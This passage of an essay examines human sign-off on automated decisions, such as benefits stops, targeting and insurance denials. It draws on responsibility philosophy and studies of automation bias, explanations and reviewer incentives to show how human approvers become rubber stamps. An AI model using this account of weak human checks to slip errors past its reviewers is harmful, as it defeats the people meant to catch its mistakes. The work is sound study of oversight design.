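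"Trivial" is an odd word for a button that decides whether a family can pay its rent. Chiodo and colleagues use it to describe how little a person influences what the machine computes, and they accept that someone who can only halt a process may have a crucial safety role. The control condition concerns influence over what happens to the family, and an officer with a working veto has plenty of that. The classification depends on how the system is described. For the mother, "no output" is the good result, and if the council described its system as choosing between "stop" and "continue", the same two buttons would offer two outputs and count as an endpoint action. A veto also demands less skill than a correction, because the officer only has to recognise that a proposal is wrong, whereas someone who must correct it has to be able to do the system's job.

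The definitions also describe what an answer could change, which may differ from how people use that power. Chiodo and colleagues classify a lender that relied only on a credit score as trivial monitoring. By their own definition the query looks real, since the lender could have decided either way. They object that a machine could have replaced the person without changing any results. That objection is reasonable, but supporting it requires a record of decisions, which the design alone cannot provide.

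### Beyond the reach of a veto

The two-button screen is a case of veto-only approval, in which the officer can stop a proposal but cannot change it or choose another. Suppose another claimant earns slightly more than he declared, so his benefit should fall by a tenth, but the system proposes to stop it altogether. The officer can either approve a decision that is too harsh or reject it and leave the benefit too high. She is responsible for which of these she chooses, but whoever designed the screen is responsible for leaving out the correct option.

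Rejecting a proposal also leaves its cause in place. Because the system computes a total function, the same file will produce the same proposal next month. If the officer can reject the stop but cannot remove the stranger's wages from the file, the mother will lose the money as soon as one later officer approves the stop.

Other harms occur because the system never makes a proposal. If it only proposes stopping payments, it will never flag a family underpaid for years because of a similar mix-up. No officer approved the underpayment, so sign-off provides no one to answer for it. Sign-off also provides no one to answer for patterns across many claims. The system might examine one housing estate much more closely than another, even if each of its proposals is correct. An officer with a veto can refuse individual proposals but can't change how closely the system examines each estate.

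People who lack the power to change a system's decisions sometimes change its inputs instead. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study of loan officers whose job was to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. The officers began altering the data to change the decisions. A benefits officer who deleted the stranger's wages before the system ran would have more influence on the claim than one who clicked "approve", though the approval log would not show it.

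### Influence, explanation and attribution

Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require endpoint actions at a minimum and preferably involved interaction. They also think greater involvement has a drawback, which they describe as an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. Their two accounts of this trade-off are not quite consistent. In their introduction, they say that making a system easier for humans to interpret makes responsibility harder to attribute, and vice versa. Later they argue that giving the person more influence makes her part in the outcome harder to explain, which in turn makes responsibility harder to attribute. In the later version, explanation and attribution get worse together, so the trade-off is between the person's influence and both of them.

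"Explainability" may mean different things in the two versions. An officer who exchanges questions with the system sees more of its reasoning, because it has to present its intermediate steps in a form she understands. An investigator who arrives afterwards has a harder job, because the officer's first answer affected the second question, which affected how she saw the case and what she said next.

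Even so, "unavoidable" seems too strong. Explaining what has happened is different from predicting what will happen, but the argument equates them. Nobody could have predicted the exchange about the mother's wages, but anyone with a full log can read how it went. Since an oracle machine is deterministic, the investigator could also rerun it with one answer changed. This works until the rerun reaches a question the officer was never asked, when the investigator has to guess her answer. Investigators could settle a lot with good logs, though Chiodo and colleagues are right that they couldn't settle everything.

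Some kinds of responsibility, including legal liability, can be assigned without tracing the cause of the harm. Chiodo and colleagues discuss *Barker v Corus* (2006), a House of Lords case about workers who developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could establish whose fibres had caused the disease. The court held that each employer that had materially increased the risk was liable in proportion to its share of the exposure, so an employer responsible for 30 per cent of the exposure would pay 30 per cent of the damages. Blame is harder to divide this way, because some of those employers may not have caused the disease at all.

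Attribution is simplest in trivial monitoring, where the record shows one click by one named person. But that person has contributed little. A council that mainly wants someone to name will therefore find it easiest to do so under the design that lets that person change the least.

### Responsibility felt and responsibility borne

Researchers have tested whether people with fewer options feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* reports the main result, and Faas and colleagues describe the procedure in more detail. In an online experiment, 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone. Near the end of each video, a signal warned of a critical situation, such as a low battery or strong wind. Ten seconds later, six actions replaced the video, including flying higher, turning left and landing immediately. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

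A simulated AI left all six actions selectable for one group and greyed out all but four, two or one for the other three groups. In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it selectable. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have a crash to answer questions about.

After that crash, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." Those who could select only one action agreed less than those who could select two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The one-action group also felt less knowledgeable about the crash and saw a weaker causal link between it and themselves. The groups' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

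This suggests designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, provided a real choice remains. But the one-action group saved significantly more drones than the others, because its only action was always the right one in the nine flights that counted. Cutting the list from six actions to four or two did not significantly increase the number saved.

Participants rejected every action in less than 2 per cent of decisions, although the paper's counts are inconsistent. Its results section lists 22 rejections in the one-action group, 11 with two actions, 6 with four and 11 with six, a total of 50, but its discussion gives 44 out of 2,800 decisions. The 2,800 also looks wrong, because the researchers excluded six of the 280 people they recruited, and the remaining 274 would have made 2,740 decisions at ten each.

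Participants could not save the drone by rejecting everything, so they had little reason to do it. A benefits officer who rejects a proposal to stop a family's payments keeps the money coming in. The one-action group therefore had less power than an officer with a working veto, who might feel more responsible than they did. The experiment is closer to a council where refusals have no effect.

The tenth flight also shows that feeling responsible differs from being responsible. No participant could have prevented that crash, yet those with six actions felt more responsible than those with one, perhaps because they thought a different choice would have worked. An officer with a working veto can make the opposite mistake and feel that the system is deciding everything.

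The feeling may still affect how people work. Among participants with at least two actions, each extra point of perceived autonomy on a seven-point scale was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy, although doing well may have made people feel more in charge. *Don't blame me* warns that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which look like alternatives but cannot improve the outcome. Adding such options to the officer's screen might make her feel more responsible without giving her more control.

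### Approving what would have gone ahead anyway

Many philosophers have accepted the principle that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives several arguments for this principle. One is that a person facing blame can fairly ask what she should have done instead, and there is no good answer if nothing else was possible. An officer whose refusals the council always overrides could ask the same question.

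Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. He imagines that Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would prefer not to reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to choose something else, Black will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of his brain to make him perform the action. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there. Frankfurt adds that a suitably programmed machine could take Black's place.

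In his view, having no alternative excuses people only when it explains what they did. He proposes that a person is not responsible for an action "if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise". Black's plan does not explain why Jones acted, so it does not excuse him.

Some critics reply that Jones did have an alternative, since he could at least have begun to decide differently. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, calls such an alternative a "flicker of freedom", too slight to be what makes Jones responsible. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, raises the deeper objection that, given what it is to act, nothing could cause a person to perform an action he cannot avoid. If she is right, Black's plan is incoherent.

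The approver's case avoids this dispute because nobody has to force her to do anything. Suppose the officer doesn't know that the council sends refused proposals to a colleague who approves everything. She reads the file, decides that the mother earns too much, and approves the stop. She could have refused, so her action was avoidable even on the traditional principle, although the outcome was inevitable.

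Fischer separates two kinds of control that we usually have together. A driver turns right in a car with a hidden steering fault that would have sent it right whichever way she turned the wheel. She has guidance control, because she steers the car to the right in the normal way, but she lacks regulative control, the power to make it go anywhere else. Fischer thinks responsibility needs only guidance control, which means acting from a decision process that is the person's own and responds to reasons.

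In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) extend this to outcomes with two examples. In the first, Sam plans to kill a mayor, and his friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would make him do it if he wavered. Sam shoots the mayor without wavering. In the second, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan cannot keep it from hitting the city, but she deflects it to a less populous district. Neither Sam nor Joan could have prevented the outcome. Fischer and Ravizza think Sam is responsible for the mayor's death, whereas Joan is responsible only for which part of the city the missile hits.

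To explain the difference, they test the sequence in two stages:

1. Keep the person's way of deciding fixed, and ask whether there is some possible situation in which she would have a reason to act differently and would do so for that reason.
2. Suppose she had acted differently, and leave out any event that did not happen but would have started a new chain leading to the same outcome. Ask whether the outcome would still have occurred.

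Sam passes both stages. The test leaves out the device because Jack never activated it, and without the device, the mayor would have lived if Sam had acted differently. Joan fails the second stage because Elizabeth's missile was already in the air.

The officer with the compliant colleague is in Sam's position. The colleague never handled this claim, so the colleague's approval doesn't count in the test, and her refusal would have kept the payments going. If she also meets the knowledge condition, she is responsible for the stop. If the finance department had already cancelled the payments overnight, and her screen let her choose only whether the change took effect today or on Friday, she would be in Joan's position, responsible for the date but not for the stop. A council could make both screens look alike, so an approval log might not show which position she was in.

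An officer's reasons for approving also matter. If she approves because she thinks the claim should end, she is not excused by an override she didn't know about. If she knew that the council reversed every refusal and approved only for that reason, then under Fischer and Ravizza's account she would not be responsible for the payments stopping, because the account excludes people who bring about an outcome solely because they believe they cannot prevent it. She would still be responsible for approving, since she could have refused and recorded her objection.

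The first stage of the test is easy to pass. An officer who approves everything might still refuse if her own name came up on the screen, and one such possible case is enough to pass. Fischer's later account sets a higher standard, "moderate" responsiveness, but the result still depends on what counts as her way of deciding. A careless officer passes if it is reading files, since she would sometimes refuse for good reasons, but she may fail if it is clicking through the queue by habit. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no criterion for telling one way of deciding from another. Failing would not necessarily excuse her if she could easily have avoided falling into the habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument about a man who gets drunk willingly and then cannot control his temper.

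The problem is harder if the family complains that the officer failed to protect them. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* discusses John, who sees a child drowning and doesn't bother to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. He may be responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. The officer seems to have the same excuse if a refusal would have achieved nothing.

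In another version, the sharks are in a pen, and someone would release them only if John dived in. This is much closer to the case of the colleague who acts only when the officer refuses. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* argues that if the free sharks excuse John, the penned ones do too, and that the same reasoning extends to cases more like Frankfurt's. Fischer and Ravizza's second stage suggests that the penned sharks don't excuse him, because the test would leave out sharks that nobody released.

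This disagreement is hard to avoid for an approver, because with the same click she stops the payments, which is an act, and fails to keep them going, which is an omission. If the argument about the sharks is right, the override excuses her for the omission, and a follower of Frankfurt has to explain why it doesn't also excuse her for the act. The family can more safely complain that a careless officer approved a proposal she should have refused, since she could have refused it whatever her colleague would have done next.

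## What the approver is in a position to know

A careless officer is easiest to blame if she could have learned something by taking care, which depends on where her information comes from. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot who makes the final decision on whether to fire. Researchers were developing cockpit systems that interpret radar and other sensor data, then show the pilot moving icons that mark each object as friend or foe, with a threat level and a likely path. The pilot relies on these icons to decide, so if one is wrong, it is unclear whether we can still hold the pilot responsible. Sparrow thinks the responsibility problem returns here, because somebody still has to answer for the machine's decisions that the pilot relied on.

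Much depends on whether the pilot has anything to compare the icon with. If he could identify the other aircraft by radio, relying on the icon alone is a choice, but in fast air combat he may not have time to use the radio. The benefits officer has more time. But her screen takes both the wages and the proposal from the same file, so reading the file carefully may only confirm the mistake, since the wages are recorded there. To find the error, she has to notice something odd, such as the employer's address, or get evidence from outside the file by ringing the employer or asking the mother. This is plainly worth doing for one claim, but whether she can do it for every claim depends on how many she handles and how long each check takes.

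### A thousand proposals, ten of them wrong

Suppose the system sends the officer 1,000 proposals and 10 are wrong (all figures here are invented). She flags 60 per cent of the wrong ones as suspicious and 5 per cent of the correct ones. If she refuses everything she flags, she stops 6 errors, approves 4, and wrongly refuses about 50 of the 990 correct proposals. About eight in nine of her flags are false alarms.

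An assessment of the approver should count both her six catches and her fifty wrong refusals, because either number alone would give a misleading picture of how useful she is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about people who work with AI, saying that a test has to measure both how well they catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

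Refusing on every flag is worthwhile only if 6A is greater than 49.5R, where A is the harm from approving a wrong proposal and R is the harm from refusing a right one. A wrong approval must therefore do more than about 8 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. This may well be true for housing benefit, where a wrong refusal costs the council some payments that it might recover later, whereas a wrong approval can leave a family without its home. So an officer who refuses on a hunch, and is wrong eight times out of nine, could be doing what she should, though a manager looking at her refusal record would probably disagree.

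The ratio depends heavily on how accurate the system is. If p is the share of proposals that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones the approver flags, and f the share of right ones she flags, then refusing the proposals she flags is worthwhile when A/R is greater than (1 − p)f / (ph). The table keeps her skill the same and changes only the system.

| Wrong proposals per 1,000 | Errors she stops | Sound proposals she refuses | How many times worse a wrong approval must be |
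|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 6 | about 50 | about 8 |
| 1 | 0.6 on average | about 50 | about 83 |

Then there is the time. At 30 seconds each, the 1,000 proposals take a little over 8 hours, or one long working day. At 20 minutes each, which is enough to ring an employer, they take about 333 hours, or nine working weeks. The council presumably bought the system to avoid spending those nine weeks. (A programmer clicking through an AI agent's permission requests faces the same arithmetic.)

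The officer could skim each proposal for 30 seconds, then spend 20 minutes on only the 56 or so she flags. That adds 18.5 hours, for a total of about 27. If her phone calls settle each case, she still stops the 6 errors and no longer refuses sound proposals. This is much better than either of the other arrangements, but the 4 errors she doesn't flag still get through. The mother's case could easily be one of them, because nothing on the screen looks wrong to someone who doesn't notice the address.

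A 60 per cent detection rate is not pessimistic either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had falsified some of the ratings. The experts detected 29 per cent of the false ratings that were off by two points, 41 per cent of those off by three and 55 per cent of those off by four.

The table also shows a dilemma for anyone who relies on sign-off. As the system improves, deferring to it becomes more reasonable and the officer's approval adds less. At one error per thousand, she will nearly always be wrong when she disagrees, and if she sensibly stops disagreeing, the system is in effect deciding alone. A bad system gives her many errors to catch, but the council then has to justify using it.

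Paying reviewers for correct results can give them less reason to check carefully as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which builds on work by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, models a worker who reviews an AI's output. The AI errs with probability p, and a worker who puts in effort e catches an error with probability q(e), so the final output is wrong with probability p(1 − q(e)). If the employer pays a bonus B for each correct result, extra effort raises the worker's chance of earning it at the rate p·q′(e). That effort is worthwhile to the worker only if B is at least c′(e)/(p·q′(e)), where c′(e) is the marginal cost of effort. As p approaches zero, the required bonus grows without limit. The paper proves a general version of this result for any scheme that pays only for observed accuracy. An employer may even do better with a less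 reliable system because it keeps people alert, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder*.

Officers aren't paid for each correct decision, and many care about the families. But even a conscientious officer may find it hard to stay suspicious through 99 sound proposals in a row. The council could plant known errors in her queue, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray monitors. She would then see errors often enough to keep looking, and the council would learn her detection rate.

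Without such a test, perhaps nobody will find out. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an analysis by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine can fail to learn whether it is better than they are. This could easily happen to the officer, because if she refuses a proposal, the payments continue and perhaps no one looks further. If she wrongly approves one, she hears about it only if the family appeals and someone tells her.

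### Deference in experiments

It is sensible to defer to a machine that is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence should have raised doubt. The European Union's AI Act names this bias as something overseers should be aware of.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

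A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course in using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others. The scores cover all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three with unaltered recommendations, the gap on the other three was about twice as large.

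Neither experiment compares wrong advice with no advice, so part of each drop may come from losing correct help. This matters for sign-off because an officer misled by a wrong proposal is in a different position from one who simply gets no help from it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that separates these effects, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline.

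The effort needed to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations that carried an AI label. They were less likely to correct a wrong annotation if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. If a council's officers can approve a proposal with one click but have to fill in a form to refuse it, the council should therefore expect fewer refusals, whatever the officers think of the proposals.

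Even when people are sent only the cases where the system is unsure, they may not catch its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such items, 76 of which the model had got wrong. Showing people the model's leading answers helped them considerably on the items it had got right but made no meaningful difference on the items it had got wrong, where they adopted its wrong answer more often than not.

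The evidence for automation bias is less uniform than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the answers and good reason to hurry. All four studies that found no bias used experts on a task from their own work, and studies of this kind that did find bias found much weaker evidence of it. The radiologists were also experts doing something close to their own work, so expertise can't be the whole explanation. A benefits officer has the expertise but may have the same reason to hurry as the Turk workers.

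People can also trust a machine too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked online participants to judge whether statements were true and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better to copy it, but they put too much weight on their own information. They also made less effort in these cases, though this reduced their accuracy only slightly. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send people the rest. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, and found that the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

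If only accuracy mattered, this result would leave very little role for human sign-off in fact-checking. Benefits decisions may be different, because the officer can find out things that aren't in the file. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which people seemed to oversee AI models successfully, and found that they had probably been helped by knowing things the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve, but even a better model won't know what the employer would say on the phone unless it is allowed to call.

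It may also help if approvers form their own view before they see the AI's. The experts in *EduPanel* seldom changed their ratings after they saw the AI's. They revised 17 per cent where the AI was right and 21 per cent where the researchers had planted an error. People who have already committed to a view seem fairly well protected from bad advice, but they also make little use of good advice. An officer could record her own decision before the system showed her its proposal, but she would then have to work through the whole file each time, and the council would be back to about nine weeks.

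### Whether explanations help

Showing the officer the system's reasons looks like an easier remedy. The usual evidence against it is a study of 228 evaluators, often cited as Harvard Business School research from 2024. The paper itself, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. The evaluators, 72 experts and 156 others who were mostly students, screened 48 real entries to a health competition against five criteria. Each worked in two of three conditions: without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and with the recommendation and a written rationale. They could always read the full entry, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

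Unaided evaluators agreed with GPT-4's verdict 54 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 73 per cent among evaluators who saw the verdict alone, and to 75 per cent among those who also saw the rationale. Most of the deference therefore came from seeing the verdict. The rationale made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on criteria that are matters of judgement rather than fact. Unaided evaluators passed 76 per cent of those entries. Seeing a bare rejection lowered the pass rate by 20 percentage points, and seeing a rejection with a rationale lowered it by 32. Experts and non-experts reacted in much the same way.

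More agreement with the AI isn't necessarily worse judgement, because some evaluators who followed it may have been applying the organisers' stricter standard. The organisers wanted to screen out more than half the entries, and the researchers set GPT-4's threshold accordingly. It passed 42 per cent, while unaided people passed 68 per cent. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports on the quality of 3,002 decisions. Both groups with AI did better than the group without, but those given rationales did no better than those given only verdicts. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that a further revision compares the decisions with those of an independent expert panel and finds that rationales led evaluators to reject more entries that the panel would have passed.

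Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found something similar on questions with known answers. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations didn't significantly change accuracy, but people who saw a neutral one followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. An exploratory analysis suggests that this increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

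The best result in favour of explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses slightly better, 80 per cent correct against 75. When the researchers kept only the cases where its output was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, though they note that this also removed the cases where AI made the most difference. The reasoning doesn't seem to have helped doctors spot errors. They followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 per cent of the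 time with it, and between 25 and 31 per cent without it.

A different kind of help, an AI assistant that supplies citations, did reduce errors in one study. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested it with people who check whether a creditor's paperwork justifies a court ruling against someone who never replied to the claim. With the assistant, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and, on most requirements, significantly faster. They made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 48 per cent fewer about the debtor's address.

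This is close to the officer's own task, and it suggests that the results differ because a citation sends the reader to the evidence, while a rationale can take its place. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that the explanation drew planners' attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge, although they accepted no more of the advice. In the benefits case, a rationale might explain that the mother's recorded wages exceed the limit for her household. That would read well and match the file, but it would not help the officer. A line stating that the system had matched the wages by surname and date of birth, and that the address did not match, would give the officer a reason to phone and check. No one has tested exactly this comparison, but that line is the first thing I would design for the screen.

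### Approvals that take seconds

Two reports describe approvals quicker than the officer's 30 seconds, though the organisations involved dispute both reports. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and a manual check of a sample had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer described adding nothing beyond a stamp of approval, and spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

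An error rate of 10 per cent belongs in the top row of the table, where a suspicion is worth acting on even if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and here a wrong approval kills people. But the check the officers described could expose only one kind of error, and a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would still pass it.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he was deeply troubled by the reports, and in September 2024 Human Rights Watch warned that Lavender and similar tools might be increasing the harm to civilians. The conflict between the military's account and the reports matters for what an approver could know, because an independent examination would have given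 the officers evidence that they could not get from a 20-second look at the machine's output.

The other report concerns Cigna, an American health insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna program called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company would cover for it. Company doctors then signed denials of the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with about 100,000 hours if each claim had taken 20 minutes.

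Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that involved no AI and sped up payment for routine claims. It also said that denials did not keep anyone from care because patients had already been treated, but a denial could still leave them with the bill. Patients in California sued in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others go ahead.

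### When not knowing is an excuse

A doctor who signs fifty denials unread knows that she hasn't checked them, even if she doesn't know that any of them is wrong. That is closer to recklessness than to ignorance, and we can blame her for it without finding an earlier mistake. The same goes for a benefits officer who realises that she is approving claims just to clear the queue. But an officer who reads the file, rings the employer and gets a wrong answer from the payroll clerk has a full excuse.

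Harder cases involve someone who does her best given what she believes, but should have known more. The standard example comes from Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). A doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes, having missed a warning about the danger in a recent issue of his medical journal, which he hadn't read. Smith calls his failure to read the journal the "benighting act" and the treatment the "unwitting wrongful act". Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame for the injury or only for neglecting the journal. A colleague who also neglected it but had no such patient seems just as negligent. Likewise, two officers may skim their piles equally carelessly when only one pile contains the mother's claim.

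The invented figures count against the idea that the officer should have known. If a conscientious officer with 30 seconds per claim misses four errors in ten, missing one is no sign that she was careless. We could reasonably expect her to catch about six of the ten, but not any particular one. So she may not be to blame for four wrong stops in every thousand proposals, even though she could have refused each of them. Sign-off leaves a responsibility gap for those four unless someone is at fault for giving her only 30 seconds. The council chose the pace and can measure the errors, so it is in much the same position as Sparrow's artillery commander, who is responsible for the shells that miss.

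Gideon Rosen argued in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) that culpable ignorance is harder to establish than we tend to think. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance, which requires an earlier failure to inform herself. If she didn't realise that this failure was wrong either, we have to look further back until we find something she did knowing it was wrong. Rosen thinks we can seldom be confident that she did any such thing. An officer who skims before approving because her manager told her the system had passed its tests may never have knowingly done wrong.

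William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be culpable without ever having knowingly done wrong, if we could reasonably have expected them to do better and they failed through something like laziness or overconfidence. This seems right about an officer who can't be bothered to look at the address. Automation bias is a less clear case. If doctors still follow bad advice after 20 hours of training, most people would probably do the same under those conditions. We can't reasonably expect each doctor to be the exception, though we can expect more of whoever sets the conditions.

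Philosophers call it tracing when they blame someone for an act because of an earlier choice, as with a man who willingly gets drunk and then cannot control his temper. (Writing on human control of AI uses the word differently. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it means being able to trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood and could influence it.) Manuel Vargas, in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), objects that people often could not have foreseen the harm when they made the earlier choice. His example is Jeff, who deliberately becomes a jerk as a teenager because he thinks it will make him popular. Years later, as a manager, he lays people off with casual cruelty. As a teenager, he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini answer that Jeff didn't need to foresee them in detail, because he could foresee that he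 would treat people badly.

By that standard, an officer who takes the approver's job can foresee that she will approve some wrong stops, though not which families they will hit. But a surgeon can also foresee that some patients will die, and nobody thinks it was wrong of her to become a surgeon. Tracing requires an earlier choice that was itself a fault, or at least a risk the person had no good reason to take. Taking a job that allows 20 minutes for each claim is neither, though taking one that allows 30 seconds might be, if she knew about the pace and could have turned the job down. But the council may have assigned her to it, and if she hadn't done the job, someone else would have had to review the same claims in the same time.

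The officer is more plausibly to blame for staying in the job without complaint than for taking it. After a month she knows the pace, and a few families may have won their appeals. If she could safely have spoken up but says nothing, she is partly to blame for the next family's loss. If she tells her manager that she can't check the claims properly and the council leaves the pace as it is, the blame falls on the council's decision instead.

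## Accepting responsibility by signing in advance

If the officer approved the stop because the payroll clerk misinformed her, and the council was careful too, nobody is to blame for what happens to the family. Some philosophers think people can close a gap like this by agreeing beforehand to be responsible for whatever goes wrong. Similarly, a father who guarantees his daughter's rent must pay it if she doesn't, however sensible it was to trust her. It is less obvious that he could agree in the same way to deserve blame for something she does.

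### A blank check for killer robots

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for the deaths in a war, and that neither the programmers nor the robot can. But they think he overlooked the option of having a person of high military or political rank accept responsibility in advance for everything the robots do, even if nothing else connects her to a particular killing. They call this "blank check" responsibility because she signs without knowing how much she will have to answer for.

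Champagne and Tonkens have in mind a president or a general as the signatory. She would have to accept blame and punishment for the robots' actions as a condition of holding office, but she would not have to use the robots. If she doubted that they would behave, she could leave them in storage. Champagne and Tonkens conclude that if nobody is willing to sign for the robots, nobody should deploy them. They suggest asking serving officers now whether they would sign, since the answers might be enough to halt the development of such weapons. They also expect fewer people to sign after seeing what happened to the last signatory, though a cynic might expect a new volunteer after every disaster.

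The signature has to connect a commander to a killing, as causation normally would. Champagne and Tonkens compare this to naming. Nothing about a chair makes "chair" the right word for it except that people agree to call it that. Champagne and Tonkens think people can likewise connect a commander to a killing by agreement, and they point to existing practices that seem to work this way.

In medical research, they argue, volunteers who give informed consent take on some of the responsibility for what follows. That is partly true. A patient who knew that an operation might damage a nerve cannot complain that the surgeon wronged her if the damage occurs despite good surgery. But nobody thinks she is to blame for the damage. She agreed to bear a risk to herself, whereas the people a robot might kill have not agreed to bear any risk.

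A ship's captain is a closer precedent, since people do blame captains for their officers' mistakes, even when no one can trace the mistake to anything the captain did. Champagne and Tonkens say that a captain accepts this responsibility when she takes the post, and they see a similar principle in the Nuremberg trials, which held commanders partly responsible for their troops. But captains and commanders have a good deal of control. They train and discipline the people under them, so when something goes wrong, there is often something they should have done. If a captain had done all of this well and a healthy navigator fainted at the wheel, investigators would want to hear from the captain, but few people would think worse of her.

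High office brings prestige, and Champagne and Tonkens think its holders give up some freedom in return. They would also praise the signatory when the robots do well. This may make it fair for the signatory to bear the risk, but it doesn't show that the signatory has done anything wrong.

### The later defence

Ten years later, *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) extended the blank check to robots of every kind, with whoever switches the robot on as the signatory. The paper compares this approach with other ways of finding a person to answer for a robot, which differ in who makes the choice and when.

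| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person volunteers | Blank check | Martyrdom |
| Others choose her | Framing | Scapegoating |

A fifth option, which they call pretense, is to treat the robot as blameworthy. They think only the blank check is just. Framing and scapegoating blame someone who never agreed to take responsibility. A martyr agrees but had nothing to do with the harm. If a Hollywood celebrity asked to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur, a decent community would refuse. The blank check also gives its signatory a reason to prevent harm, which she can do by training the robot for longer or leaving it switched off.

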